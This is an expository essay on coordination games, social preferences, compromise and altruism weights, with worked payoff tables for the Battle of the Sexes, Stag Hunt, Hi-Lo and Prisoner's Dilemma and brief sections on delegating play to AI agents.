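# Social and Interdependent Preferences, Compromise and Coordination among Agents

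## Coordination games, equilibria and social preferences

A social preference is a preference over outcomes that depends on more than what the agent itself receives. People act on social preferences when they give money to a stranger, or when they turn down a profitable deal because the other side would gain far more. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) reviewed laboratory and field evidence and concluded that a large majority of people have social preferences of some sort.

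Social preferences bear on coordination problems, in which agents would all gain by acting together but could do so in several ways. Suppose two firms want a shared technical standard, but each prefers its own. Their products will be incompatible if both insist on their own standard, but also if each adopts the other's. Concern for the other side therefore does not obviously help, and working out when it does requires some terms from game theory.

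### Payoffs, utility and equilibrium

Game theorists use the word "game" for any situation in which at least one agent can do best for itself only by anticipating what others will do. The agents, or players, need not be people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* mentions a bear, a bee, a firm and a country as possible players. Each player has a set of actions, and a combination of actions, one per player, produces an outcome. In the simplest games the players choose simultaneously, meaning that each commits to an action without knowing what the others have chosen. Two firms can therefore play a simultaneous game even if they fix their marketing plans months apart.

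The material payoff of an outcome, x, is what a player itself receives, such as money, food or time, leaving aside any concern for others. Utility, u, is a number that represents the player's preferences, taking into account all its concerns, selfish or social. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of felt satisfaction. Many now follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined it as a summary of consistent choice. If an agent chooses a over b and b over c, then u(a) > u(b) > u(c). When only the order matters, 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When a player has to weigh risks, the gaps between the numbers also matter. For a purely self-interested, risk-neutral player, u = x.

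Keeping x and u apart prevents the common mistake of reading game theory as a theory of selfish people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two saints. One wishes only to feed the children of Calcutta, the other only to feed the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. Neither saint is selfish, but because they want different things, each does best to nominate her own city whatever the other does, and they end up with the smallest donation.

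A player's best reply is the action that gives it the highest utility, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no player gains by changing its own action alone. John Nash set out the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) and developed it in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) for players who act without collaborating or communicating. He also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise.

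Nash gave an argument for expecting players to end up in an equilibrium. Suppose that a theory predicts what each player will do and that all the players know the theory. If the prediction is not a Nash equilibrium, some player would gain by departing from it, so the prediction would fail. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) points out that this argument assumes there is exactly one rational prediction. Many games have several equilibria, and in those games the argument does not establish that players will reach one.

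### Five games

Five small games for two players show where the trouble lies. In each cell player 1's material payoff comes first.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to see a film together, but player 1 prefers film A and player 2 prefers film B.

| Battle of the Sexes | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both outcomes in which the players choose the same film are equilibria. At (A, A), player 2 would prefer that they both see the other film, but switching alone would lower player 2's payoff from 1 to 0.

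In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Again there are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. The players agree that both hunting stag is better, but the risk of catching nothing may deter them.

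Hi-Lo has neither a conflict of interest nor a safe option.

| Hi-Lo | Player 2: High | Player 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

High-High and Low-Low are both equilibria, the second of them plainly a waste.

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from two arrested robbers. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. If both stay silent, they serve two years each, and if both confess, they serve five. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner and confessing as defecting. Economists label the payoffs T (temptation) = 4, R (reward) = 3, P (punishment) = 2 and S (the sucker's payoff) = 0.

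| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1: defect | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

By defecting, a player gets 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 2 rather than 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium when u = x, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. Concern for the other player can change the utilities enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium too, and the players then face a choice between the two equilibria.

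Chierichetti, Kleinberg and Oren (2013), in *On Discrete Preferences and Coordination*, describe the Battle of the Sexes as a game in which the players have a reason to compromise, that is, to accept something other than their favourite to reach a joint outcome, but no way to average between the options. The fifth game gives the couple a middle option by adding a third film, M, which both like moderately.

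| With a middle option | Player 2: A | Player 2: M | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: M | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

All three matches are equilibria, and the two payoffs add up to 4 in each. The middle option divides this total more equally but doesn't increase it.

### Why best replies do not settle the matter

In Hi-Lo, reasoning about best replies does not establish that players should choose High, even though High seems the obvious answer. Let p be the probability that player 2 chooses High. Player 1 expects 2p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better whenever p is above one third. Player 2 reasons in the same way about player 1. The value of p therefore depends on how likely player 2 thinks player 1 is to choose High, which depends on what player 2 thinks player 1 expects, and so on indefinitely.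 Adding more layers never determines p. If both players expect Low, each does best by choosing Low, because switching to High alone would reduce that player's payoff.

Game theorists have devised many stricter versions of Nash equilibrium, called refinements, but these do not help here. Each player would lose by deviating from any match in Hi-Lo or the two film games. Van Damme notes that such strict equilibria satisfy every refinement.

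The Battle of the Sexes has two equilibria in which the players choose the same film and a third in which each randomises, choosing its own favourite with probability 3/4. This leaves the other player indifferent between the films. In the third equilibrium, they choose the same film with probability only 3/8. Because they often fail to coordinate, each receives 3/4 on average, less than the 1 a player gets by going along to the other's favourite.

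Yet John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's well-known 1988 theory prescribes this poor outcome. They tried to select a single equilibrium for every game from its mathematical structure alone. The two players' positions in the Battle of the Sexes are symmetric, so such a theory has no reason to favour either player, and only the randomised equilibrium treats them alike. To settle on (A, A) or (B, B), the players need something that is not in the payoff table.

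A middle option is not enough by itself either. If the players randomise over all three films, the equilibrium probabilities are 6/11 for one's own favourite, 3/11 for M and 2/11 for the other's favourite. They meet with probability 3/11 and each have an expected payoff of 6/11, which is less than they would get by randomising without M, because the third film gives them another way to miss each other.

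### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player prefers it to every other equilibrium. High-High in Hi-Lo and hunting stag together in the Stag Hunt are both payoff dominant. The two film games have no payoff-dominant equilibrium because the players rank the matches in opposite orders.

Risk dominance concerns what a player stands to lose by being wrong about what the other will do. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is better when the other player is equally likely to choose either action. In Hi-Lo, this is the High equilibrium, since High has an average payoff of 1 and Low has 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, it is the hare equilibrium, since hare has an average payoff of 3 and stag has 2. A self-interested hunter should hunt the stag only if the other hunter is more than 3/4 likely to do the same.

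An equivalent test also covers two-by-two games in which the players' payoffs differ. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the Stag Hunt the products are 1 × 1 for stag and 3 × 3 for hare. In the Battle of the Sexes they are 3 × 1 and 1 × 3, a tie, so neither match is risk dominant. If the choice is only between the middle film, M, and one of the others, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for M and 3 for the other film, so matching on M is risk dominant. Self-interested players thus have some reason to favour M even without a taste for fairness. The reason is weak, though, because a player 1 who thinks player 2 equally likely to choose any of the three films still does best with A, which brings 1 on average, while M brings 2/3.

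In the Stag Hunt the two criteria conflict, and theorists disagree about which should prevail. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance because they thought rational players can rely on one another to see their common interest. Van Damme finds their arguments less than compelling, and he reports Robert Aumann's objection to the idea that talking beforehand would help. The objection applies to a version in which hunting hare yields 3 if the other player hunts stag but only 2 if the other also hunts hare. Even a player who intends to hunt hare then gains by persuading the other to hunt stag, so a promise to hunt stag conveys no information. The objection is much weaker when hunting hare always yields 3, because a hare hunter then gains nothing by misleading the other player.

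Hans Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that if each player observes the payoffs with a slight error, both may be almost certain that hunting stag together is best and still not do it. Each must consider that the other may have seen slightly different payoffs, and that the other is also unsure what they saw. In their model, these doubts lead both players to choose the risk-dominant action.

### Focal points

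Payoff dominance and risk dominance depend only on the payoffs, but real players also know what the options are called, who usually does what, and what happened last time. Thomas Schelling made this knowledge central to the theory of coordination. In *Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a focal point as a clue from which each player can guess "what the other expects him to expect to be expected to do". In other words, a focal point is an outcome that agents expect each other to choose because it stands out.

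Schelling found that the outcomes people coordinate on without communicating are usually prominent and also unique. People who had to meet without talking went to the crossroads when their map showed many houses and one crossroads, and most went to the house when it showed one house and many crossroads. What counts as prominent depends on the people involved, since only mathematicians would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular field.

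Focal points help players coordinate even when their interests conflict. In Schelling's version of the Battle of the Sexes, two players each write heads or tails. If both write heads, the first earns $3 and the second $2, and if both write tails, these payoffs are reversed. In his informal sample, most people in both roles wrote heads, even though the second player would have earned more if both had written tails. The disadvantaged player gives way because the other will expect it, not necessarily out of kindness.

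Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, states the general principle that anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect each other to play it, which makes playing it rational. This reasoning applies only to equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a self-interested player who expects the other to cooperate does best by defecting, however prominent mutual cooperation is. In Hi-Lo, High stands out as best for both players. In the film game with three options, M stands out as the only match with equal payoffs. With only A and B, the payoffs favour neither film, so the players must use something like alphabetical order. This clue gives player 2 a reason to choose A only if player 2 expects player 1 to follow it too.

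### Four objects of social concern

A social preference changes players' utilities, whereas a focal point changes only what they expect of each other. How the utilities change depends on which aspect of the other player the agent cares about, and there are at least four possibilities. Suppose player 1 in the Battle of the Sexes is deciding whether to go to film B.

Player 1 may care about player 2's payoff. At (B, B), player 1 may then value the 3 that player 2 receives in itself, or care about the gap between 3 and 1. Economists began to study such preferences seriously after laboratory experiments in the 1980s, in which people dividing sums of money departed systematically from self-interest.

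Caring about the other's satisfaction differs from caring about their material payoff, because player 2 may have social preferences too. If player 2 would feel bad about dragging player 1 to the wrong film, (B, B) satisfies player 2 less than the payoff of 3 suggests, and player 1 has less reason to choose B. Economists call utilities interdependent when one agent's utility depends on another's utility and not only on the other's material payoff. In 1881, Francis Edgeworth described agents who seek their own pleasure plus some fraction of another's.

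Intentions can matter even when the outcome stays the same. Player 1 may gladly go to film B if player 2 seems to have meant well, but stay away if player 2 seems to be forcing the choice, even if that leaves player 1 worse off. Matthew Rabin formalized this idea in an influential 1993 model in which players respond to kindness with kindness and to unkindness with unkindness.

Player 1 may also have no fixed ranking of the films until it considers what player 2 wants. It might prefer A if player 2 most wants A, and B if player 2 most wants B. An ordering that depends on a hypothesis about what another agent most prefers is called a conditional preference. Player 1 need not wish to benefit player 2. Someone can come to like a band because a friend likes it, without meaning to do the friend a favour. The engineer Wynn Stirling built a theory of games on such preferences in a 2012 book. If player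 2's ranking depends on player 1's in the same way, neither can settle its ranking before the other does, so a theory of this kind needs a way to resolve this circularity.

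## What compromise is and when it is rational

The Oxford English Dictionary, quoted in the reference entry *Compromise*, defines compromise in terms of "concessions on both sides". Ordinary usage is looser. In the film games, the word could describe conceding to the other player's favourite, choosing a middle option, or giving up material payoff for the other player's sake. Only the last requires a social preference.

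### Three meanings of compromise

In the Battle of the Sexes, each player receives 3 if both choose its favourite film, 1 if both choose the other's favourite, and 0 if they choose differently. If player 1 prefers film A and believes that player 2 will insist on B with probability q, it expects 3(1 − q) from A and q from B, so B is better whenever q is above 3/4. A selfish player 1 who is 90 per cent sure that player 2 will insist expects 0.3 from A and 0.9 from B, and therefore concedes. Someone who sees player 1 choose B can't tell whether player 1 is considerate or merely expected player 2 to insist.

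Choosing the middle film, M, is closer to the dictionary's sense, because both players give something up and each receives 2 instead of 3. A selfish player will also choose M if it is confident enough that the other will. Identifying the middle outcome is harder in general, because it requires comparing one agent's loss with another's gain. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, propose measuring an outcome's worth to an agent by the share of all possible outcomes that the agent ranks no higher than that outcome. The compromise is the outcome that makes the smaller of the two agents' shares as large as possible.

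Suppose two politicians must choose a policy x between 0 and 1. The first wants x as low as possible and the second wants it as high as possible. The utility 1 − x represents the first politician's ranking, and either x or √x can represent the second's, because both rise with x. Maximising the smaller utility gives x = 0.5 if we use x for the second politician and about 0.38 if we use √x, although neither politician's ranking has changed. Echenique and Núñez's shares give 0.5 in both cases. But their measure ignores how strongly the agents feel, so a version of the rule for the three films would select M even if M gave each player a payoff of only 1.1, barely more than going along with the other's favourite.

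Selfish agents can reach this kind of compromise if someone gives them a suitable procedure. One such procedure is Echenique and Núñez's multimatum, in which the first agent offers a set of policies. The second agent either picks a policy from it or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first agent must pick. If the first politician offers only the lowest 30 per cent of the range, the second replies with the highest 30 per cent, and the lowest policy the first can then pick is 0.7. Offering the lower half leads to 0.5, and no other offer gets the first politician a lower policy. An arbiter can impose this procedure without knowing what either side wants. But the agents must take turns and see each other's proposals, which a couple choosing films separately cannot do.

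The third kind of compromise occurs when player 1 goes to B although A would give player 1 a higher expected payoff. If q is 0.6, player 1 expects 1.2 from A and 0.6 from B, so going to B lowers player 1's expected payoff by 0.6 and raises player 2's from 0.4 to 1.8. Going to B is a sacrifice of this sort whenever q lies between 1/4 and 3/4. If q is below 1/4, going to B lowers both players' expected payoffs, because player 2 is probably going to A.

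### The argument for rational compromise

A theory that equates rationality with selfishness would count such a sacrifice as a mistake. The case against that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice is rational if it best satisfies the agent's preferences, given the agent's beliefs.
2. Preferences may concern what happens to others.
3. An agent with such preferences may prefer an outcome that is not materially best for itself.
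4. Therefore an agent can rationally compromise even if nobody enforces the compromise with rewards or penalties.

Suppose that player 1 values each unit of player 2's payoff half as much as a unit of its own. With q at 0.6, player 1 gives up 0.6 so that player 2 can gain 1.4, which player 1 values at 0.7. Going to B is then rational for player 1, even without a contract or threat.

Premise 2 is the least controversial, since utility can reflect any concern, and Fehr and Charness concluded that most people have social concerns. In *Theory of Conditional Games*, Stirling (2012) goes further and lets an agent's whole ranking vary with the preferences of others.

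The conclusion covers only what one agent may rationally do, so two such agents may still fail to meet. Suppose each player gives the other's payoff half the weight of their own and thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to insist. Both then concede, so player 1 goes to B, player 2 goes to A, and each receives nothing.

### Sympathy and commitment

An agent can prefer to go to B and still be compromising. In the example, counting player 2's payoff at half weight gives player 1 a utility of 3.5 at (A, A) and 2.5 at (B, B), so player 1 still favours (A, A) and has something to regret at (B, B). Concern for player 2 has only lowered the value of q at which player 1 concedes, from 3/4 to 7/12. The objection that such an agent is simply doing what it wants does hold for one who cares so much about player 2 that it ranks (B, B) first. That agent gives up material payoff but gets its favourite outcome,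 so it compromises in x but not in u.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a deeper difficulty about the word "prefer" by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, as in Sen's example of someone who becomes sick on learning that other people are being tortured. He called action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person takes pleasure in others' pleasure and suffers from their pain. He initially defined commitment as choosing an act that one believes will bring one less welfare than an available alternative.

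Sen then widened the definition of commitment to cover acts that are best for the agent, provided that the agent would have chosen them even if they were not. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, therefore reads Sen as distinguishing sympathy from commitment by the reason for the choice, whatever its effect on the agent's welfare. A sympathetic player 1 goes to film B because watching player 2 enjoy it will be pleasant, and would stay away otherwise. A committed player 1 goes because it promised to, or because it is player 2's turn to choose, and would go even if it did not expect to enjoy the evening.

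If "preference" means a ranking by personal welfare, commitment is a problem for premise 1, because the premise then implies that a player who keeps a costly promise acts irrationally. Sen responded by loosening the link between choice and welfare. In a passage that *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes, he described choice as a possible compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare may be only one.

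Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, shares many of Sen's concerns but argues that economists should keep a single concept of preference and study the many factors that determine it. If those factors include promises and principles, premise 1 covers committed choices too. This seems the better way to state the argument, as long as we remember that a higher u need not mean the agent is better off.

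The distinction also matters for coordination. Peacock points out that people who act from sympathy must discount the pleasure they hope for by the chance that the act will fail to help. Player 1's sympathetic concession thus depends on how likely player 2 is to be at B. A player committed to taking turns is easier to predict, because they go to B whenever it is B's turn. A commitment to always giving way would be just as predictable but much less useful, because two players who held to it would never see a film together.

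### Whether the argument is empty

If preferences can include any motive, one can explain every choice by adding a preference for making it. For example, one can explain why a player throws money into a river by saying that the player preferred to throw it away. Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2026) report in *The pursuit of happiness* the criticism that a theory with such a broad notion of utility risks becoming tautological. On this view, premise 3 makes compromise rational only because it could make any choice rational.

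A defender can correctly reply that the argument is about what is possible, and that one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that rational agents must always pursue their own material payoff. But this does not explain why a particular agent compromised.

To explain choices by a preference, we need to infer the preference from some choices and test it on others. An agent that values another's payoff at half its own should give up 1 so that the other gains 3, but not so that the other gains 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to cooperate. If it won't give up 1 so that the other gains 3, we have misdescribed its preferences. If we then invent a new preference to fit each new choice, we can't predict anything, and the objection that the explanation is empty is correct.

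Another safeguard is to ask where the supposed preference came from. If agents with that preference would tend to do badly and disappear, or if nobody would have a reason to build them, we should hesitate to rely on it as an explanation.

### How preferences evolve

An agent that gives up material payoff seems bound to lose out to agents that do not. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed a way to examine this, now known as the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, preferences determine how agents behave, behaviour determines their material payoffs, and preferences that bring higher material payoffs become more common. The agents need not care about spreading their preferences.

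*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) separates two effects of a social preference in such models. It directly lowers the agent's payoff, because the agent no longer maximises that payoff, but it can also change how others treat the agent, provided that they can see what the agent wants. The direct loss from a slight departure from selfishness is almost zero, so even a modest improvement in how others respond can leave the agent better off. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why people retaliate even when it is too late to prevent the harm. Agents disposed to retaliate can still be more successful.

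The same reasoning can favour stubbornness. Suppose that some agents would rather stay at home than see their partner's film, and that everyone can recognise them. A selfish partner does best to give way, so the stubborn agent receives 3 and the partner 1. This advantage shrinks as stubborn agents become more common, because they are paired with each other more often. If a share s of a population always insists and the rest always yield, an insister earns 3(1 − s) on average and a yielder earns s. The two earn the same when s is 3/4. Everyone then averages 3/4, and partners choose the same film only three times in eight, as in the equilibrium in which selfish players randomise.

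Evolution may lead to better outcomes than this when more preferences are possible. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, build on an argument known as the secret handshake. Mutants who behave like everyone else towards the existing population, but recognise one another and coordinate, will earn more than the rest. In the Battle of the Sexes, mutants who always meet would average 2 among themselves if each is equally likely to have either role. Evolution can therefore escape wasteful outcomes, but this argument does not determine which film the players see, because their payoffs add up to 4 whichever film they both choose. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) makes the related point that an asymmetric game may have many outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

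The approach's weak point is that it relies on visible preferences. An agent could benefit from appearing cooperative and then defect. Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. In their model, greater cognitive sophistication is costly but gives an agent some chance of deceiving less sophisticated ones. For a broad class of games, an outcome that maximises total material payoff is stable if and only if the gain from deviating unilaterally is smaller than what they call the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest available ratio of the cost of extra sophistication to the chance it gives of deceiving the least sophisticated agents.

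In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 4 − 3 = 1 by defecting on a cooperator. Suppose the smallest payoff loss from any method of deception is 0.6, and that method works half the time. The average loss per successful deception is then 1.2, which exceeds the gain, so mutual cooperation can last. If the payoff loss is 0.4, the average is only 0.8, and cooperation is unstable.

Social preferences can also spread even when other agents cannot see them, if agents with similar preferences meet more often than by chance. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that when agents choose their partners, both selfish preferences and preferences for the highest total payoff can fail to prevail, so partner choice does not simply favour generous agents.

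Princepe and colleagues consider a faster kind of change, in which people adjust how much they care about others according to whether caring makes them happier. Worse-off people tend to develop concern for happier ones, while the best-off tend to remain selfish. In a couple who always saw film A, the player receiving 1 would start to care about the player receiving 3 before the reverse happened. This concern would make the arrangement easier to accept, but the payoffs would remain just as unequal. The model is theoretical and assumes that people can observe and compare one another's happiness.

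### Delegating to an observable agent

People who cannot show others their preferences may be able to send a representative whose instructions others can see. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, trace this idea to Fershtman and colleagues (1991), who studied agents with public contracts, and to Tennenholtz (2004), who had players submit computer programs that can read each other. Both arrangements can sustain cooperation that selfish players could not otherwise achieve.

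In Ao and Wu's model, people delegate to AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each person chooses either a restricted system that can only cooperate or an unrestricted one, and sees the other's choice before play begins. Some people are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get extra utility from mutual cooperation, but nobody can tell which type the other person is. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 and an extra utility of 2, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they think the other person is at least 2/3 likely to cooperate. If they make up half the population and have no AI systems to commit them to cooperating, everyone defects and receives 2.

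When the restricted system is available, a third of the conditional cooperators adopt it in equilibrium. Other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating with the adopters, while selfish people exploit them. Selfish people now earn about 2.33 on average and conditional cooperators about 1.94. The conditional cooperators' utility has nevertheless risen from 2 to 2.5.

If preferences spread according to material earnings, conditional cooperators become rarer until they make up two fifths of the population, at which point nobody uses the restricted system any more. If people can see which system the other has chosen only 80 per cent of the time, its use ends earlier, when conditional cooperators make up one half. The outcome can be better if people may refuse to play. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the restricted system and refuses to play with anyone who has not, and both types earn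 3. Other equilibria still favour the selfish. These results assume that there are only two types of people and that preferences follow material success, so they show a possible danger of visible commitment but do not predict that it will occur.

### Two designers

Delegation seems even less likely to help when the problem is to agree on one of several equilibria. Suppose two designers each build an agent to play the Battle of the Sexes, and each designer receives their own agent's material payoff. Each agent can either insist on its designer's favourite film or yield.

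| The designers' game | Designer 2: insist | Designer 2: yield |
|---|---|---|
| Designer 1: insist | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Designer 1: yield | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two insisting agents go to different films, and so do two yielding agents. The designers do best if one builds an insister and the other a yielder, but each wants to be the one with the insister. This is the Battle of the Sexes again with new labels, since insisting means choosing A for player 1 and B for player 2. It has the same three equilibria, including the wasteful one in which both sides randomise.

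*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) contains a more general result about language models that each advise some of the players in a game and try to do well for those clients. If each model advises people in only one of the game's roles, and the game is played once, the equilibria among the models lead to the same outcomes as the Nash equilibria of the original game. The two designers are in that position, so moving the decision up to them neither adds nor removes an equilibrium. The result need not hold for a model with clients in both roles, because both sides' payoffs would then affect how it advises.

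Better control over the agents would not help either. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) distinguishes problems of control from problems of cooperation when several AI systems act for several people. Two insisters that fail to coordinate are doing exactly what their designers built them to do, but the value of each design depends on the other. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point about the market for AI agents in general.

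The deadlock ends if designer 1 publishes an insister first and cannot alter it, because designer 2 then does best to build a yielder. This secures a match but gives both designers a reason to rush.

Building a more flexible agent can put a designer at a disadvantage when the other designer can count on that flexibility. Designer 2 could build an agent that inspects its opponent, yields to an insister and insists against a yielder. It would always coordinate with an agent of either fixed type. But once designer 1 knows that designer 2 has built such an agent, designer 1 does best to build an insister and collect 3, leaving designer 2 with 1.

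The designers can share the gains more equally if their agents both see the same coin toss. Suppose that both agents go to A on heads and to B on tails. Each designer then expects 2, and a designer who switched to an insister would expect only 1.5. Neither designer needs to care about the other for this to work. They must build agents that read the coin in the same way, but neither has a reason to hold out for either reading, since heads could equally well stand for B.

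## Altruism: giving weight to another's payoff or satisfaction

The simplest social preference adds a fixed share of another agent's material payoff to one's own:

u = own payoff + λ × other's payoff

λ is the altruism weight. A player with λ = 0 is selfish. A player with λ = 1/2 will give up 1 unit of payoff if the other gains more than 2, and a player with λ = 1 cares only about the sum of the two payoffs. A player with negative λ is spiteful and will give up some of their own payoff to make the other worse off.

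In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth expressed altruism as P + λΠ, where P is a person's own pleasure and Π another's, and called λ a coefficient of effective sympathy. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) describes a version from the 1880s in which the weights on the two payoffs add up to one. Putting a weight of 2/3 on one's own payoff and 1/3 on the other person's is equivalent to setting λ = 1/2, because only the ratio of the weights affects choices.

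Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the players' total payoff to each player's own. With two players, this gives a player's own payoff a weight of 1 + α and the other's a weight of α, so the relative weight on the other's payoff is λ = α/(1 + α). λ stays below 1 however large α is, because the total also includes the player's own payoff.

Psychologists express the weight as an angle, called social value orientation. The angle describes a person's choice among all the points on a circle, where distance to the right is money for that person and distance upwards is money for a stranger. Someone who maximises own payoff + λ × other's payoff picks the point whose angle θ from the horizontal satisfies tan θ = λ. Selfishness corresponds to 0°, λ = 1/2 to about 27° and λ = 1 to 45°. At 90° the person cares only about the stranger, which no finite λ can represent.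 Angles just below zero indicate mild spite.

Researchers estimate the angle from a series of choices between ways of dividing money. They cannot fully infer a person's motive from it, since someone who mainly wants equal shares would pick the point at 45°, as would someone who gives both people's payoffs equal weight.

### The Stag Hunt and Hi-Lo

Suppose that both hunters in the Stag Hunt have the same λ. Player 1 then has these utilities:

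| Player 1's utility | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: stag | 4 + 4λ | 3λ |
| Player 1: hare | 3 | 3 + 3λ |

Let p be the probability that player 2 hunts stag. Player 1 expects 3λ + p(4 + λ) from hunting stag and 3 + 3λ − 3λp from hunting hare. Hunting stag is at least as good when p is at least 3/(4(1 + λ)).

The required confidence thus falls from 75 per cent for a selfish hunter to 50 per cent at λ = 1/2 and 37.5 per cent at λ = 1. Altruism has this effect because a hunter who goes after a hare while the other waits for the stag lowers the other's payoff by 4. Above λ = 1/2, hunting stag together becomes risk dominant as well as payoff dominant.

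Both players hunting hare is still an equilibrium at every λ. If player 2 hunts hare, player 2 receives 3 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 would lose 3 by switching to stag without helping player 2. Two very altruistic hunters who expect each other to hunt hare will therefore both do so. Altruism lowers how confident each must be that the other will hunt stag, but each still needs a reason to expect it, and that reason is harder to find if neither knows how altruistic the other is.

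Altruism makes no difference in Hi-Lo. The players receive the same payoff in every cell, so caring about the other multiplies each utility by 1 + λ. Player 1 still prefers High only if they think player 2 is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, and Low-Low is still an equilibrium. The same is true of any game in which the players' payoffs always coincide.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, altruism can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, which it is not for selfish players. Suppose each player gives weight λ to the other's payoff. Against a cooperator, player 1 gets 3 + 3λ from cooperating and 4 from defecting, so cooperating is a best reply once λ reaches 1/3. Against a defector, player 1 gets 4λ from cooperating and 2 + 2λ from defecting, so defecting remains a best reply until λ exceeds 1.

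Between these values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but each will cooperate only if they think the probability that the other will cooperate is at least (2 − 2λ)/(1 + λ). This threshold is 86 per cent at λ = 0.4, 50 per cent at λ = 0.6 and 22 per cent at λ = 0.8. Altruism therefore creates an equilibrium selection problem like the one in the Stag Hunt.

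Powers and colleagues give λ > (T − R)/(R − S) as the general condition for mutual cooperation to become an equilibrium. The numerator is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and the denominator is what the cooperator loses. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium as long as λ is below (P − S)/(T − P), so their conclusion that altruism above the first threshold selects the cooperative outcome is too strong.

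The order of the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. With another common set, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperating becomes the best reply to a defector at λ = 1/4, but it becomes the best reply to a cooperator only at λ = 2/3. Between these weights a player wants to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. The equilibria without randomising are as follows:

| Altruism weight | Payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0 | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
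|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | Both defect |
| 1/4 to 1/3 | Both defect | One cooperates |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Both cooperate, or both defect | One cooperates |
| 2/3 to 1 | Both cooperate, or both defect | Both cooperate |
| Above 1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

When only one player cooperates, that player receives 0 and the other receives 5. The total of 5 is more than the 2 that two defectors share, which is why a moderately altruistic player is willing to cooperate alone. But the players must now settle which of them will do so. If they randomise in equilibrium with λ = 1/2, each cooperates with probability 2/3. The probability is 4/9 that both cooperate, 4/9 that exactly one does, and 1/9 that neither does. Each player then receives 23/9, or about 2.6, on average, which is well above the 1 that selfish players receive but below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

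### The film games

In the Battle of the Sexes, player 1's utility is 3 + λ if both see film A and 1 + 3λ if both see film B. The difference is 2(1 − λ), so player 1 cares less about which film they see as λ rises towards 1. At λ = 1 the conflict disappears because both players value either match at 4, but they still have two equally good equilibria and no reason to expect one more than the other.

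In the randomised equilibrium that Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects, each player chooses their own favourite film with probability (3 + λ)/(4 + 4λ). The two players see the same film 37.5 per cent of the time at λ = 0, 49 per cent at λ = 1/2 and 50 per cent at λ = 1. Even with full concern for each other (λ = 1), they coordinate no more often than if each had tossed a coin to choose a film.

When λ is above 1, each player prefers the other's favourite film. With λ = 2, player 1 values the match on A at 5 and the match on B at 7, while player 2 ranks them the other way round. The conflict returns with the roles reversed, as when two people each insist that the other go through a door first. The probability of a match falls again, to 49 per cent at λ = 2.

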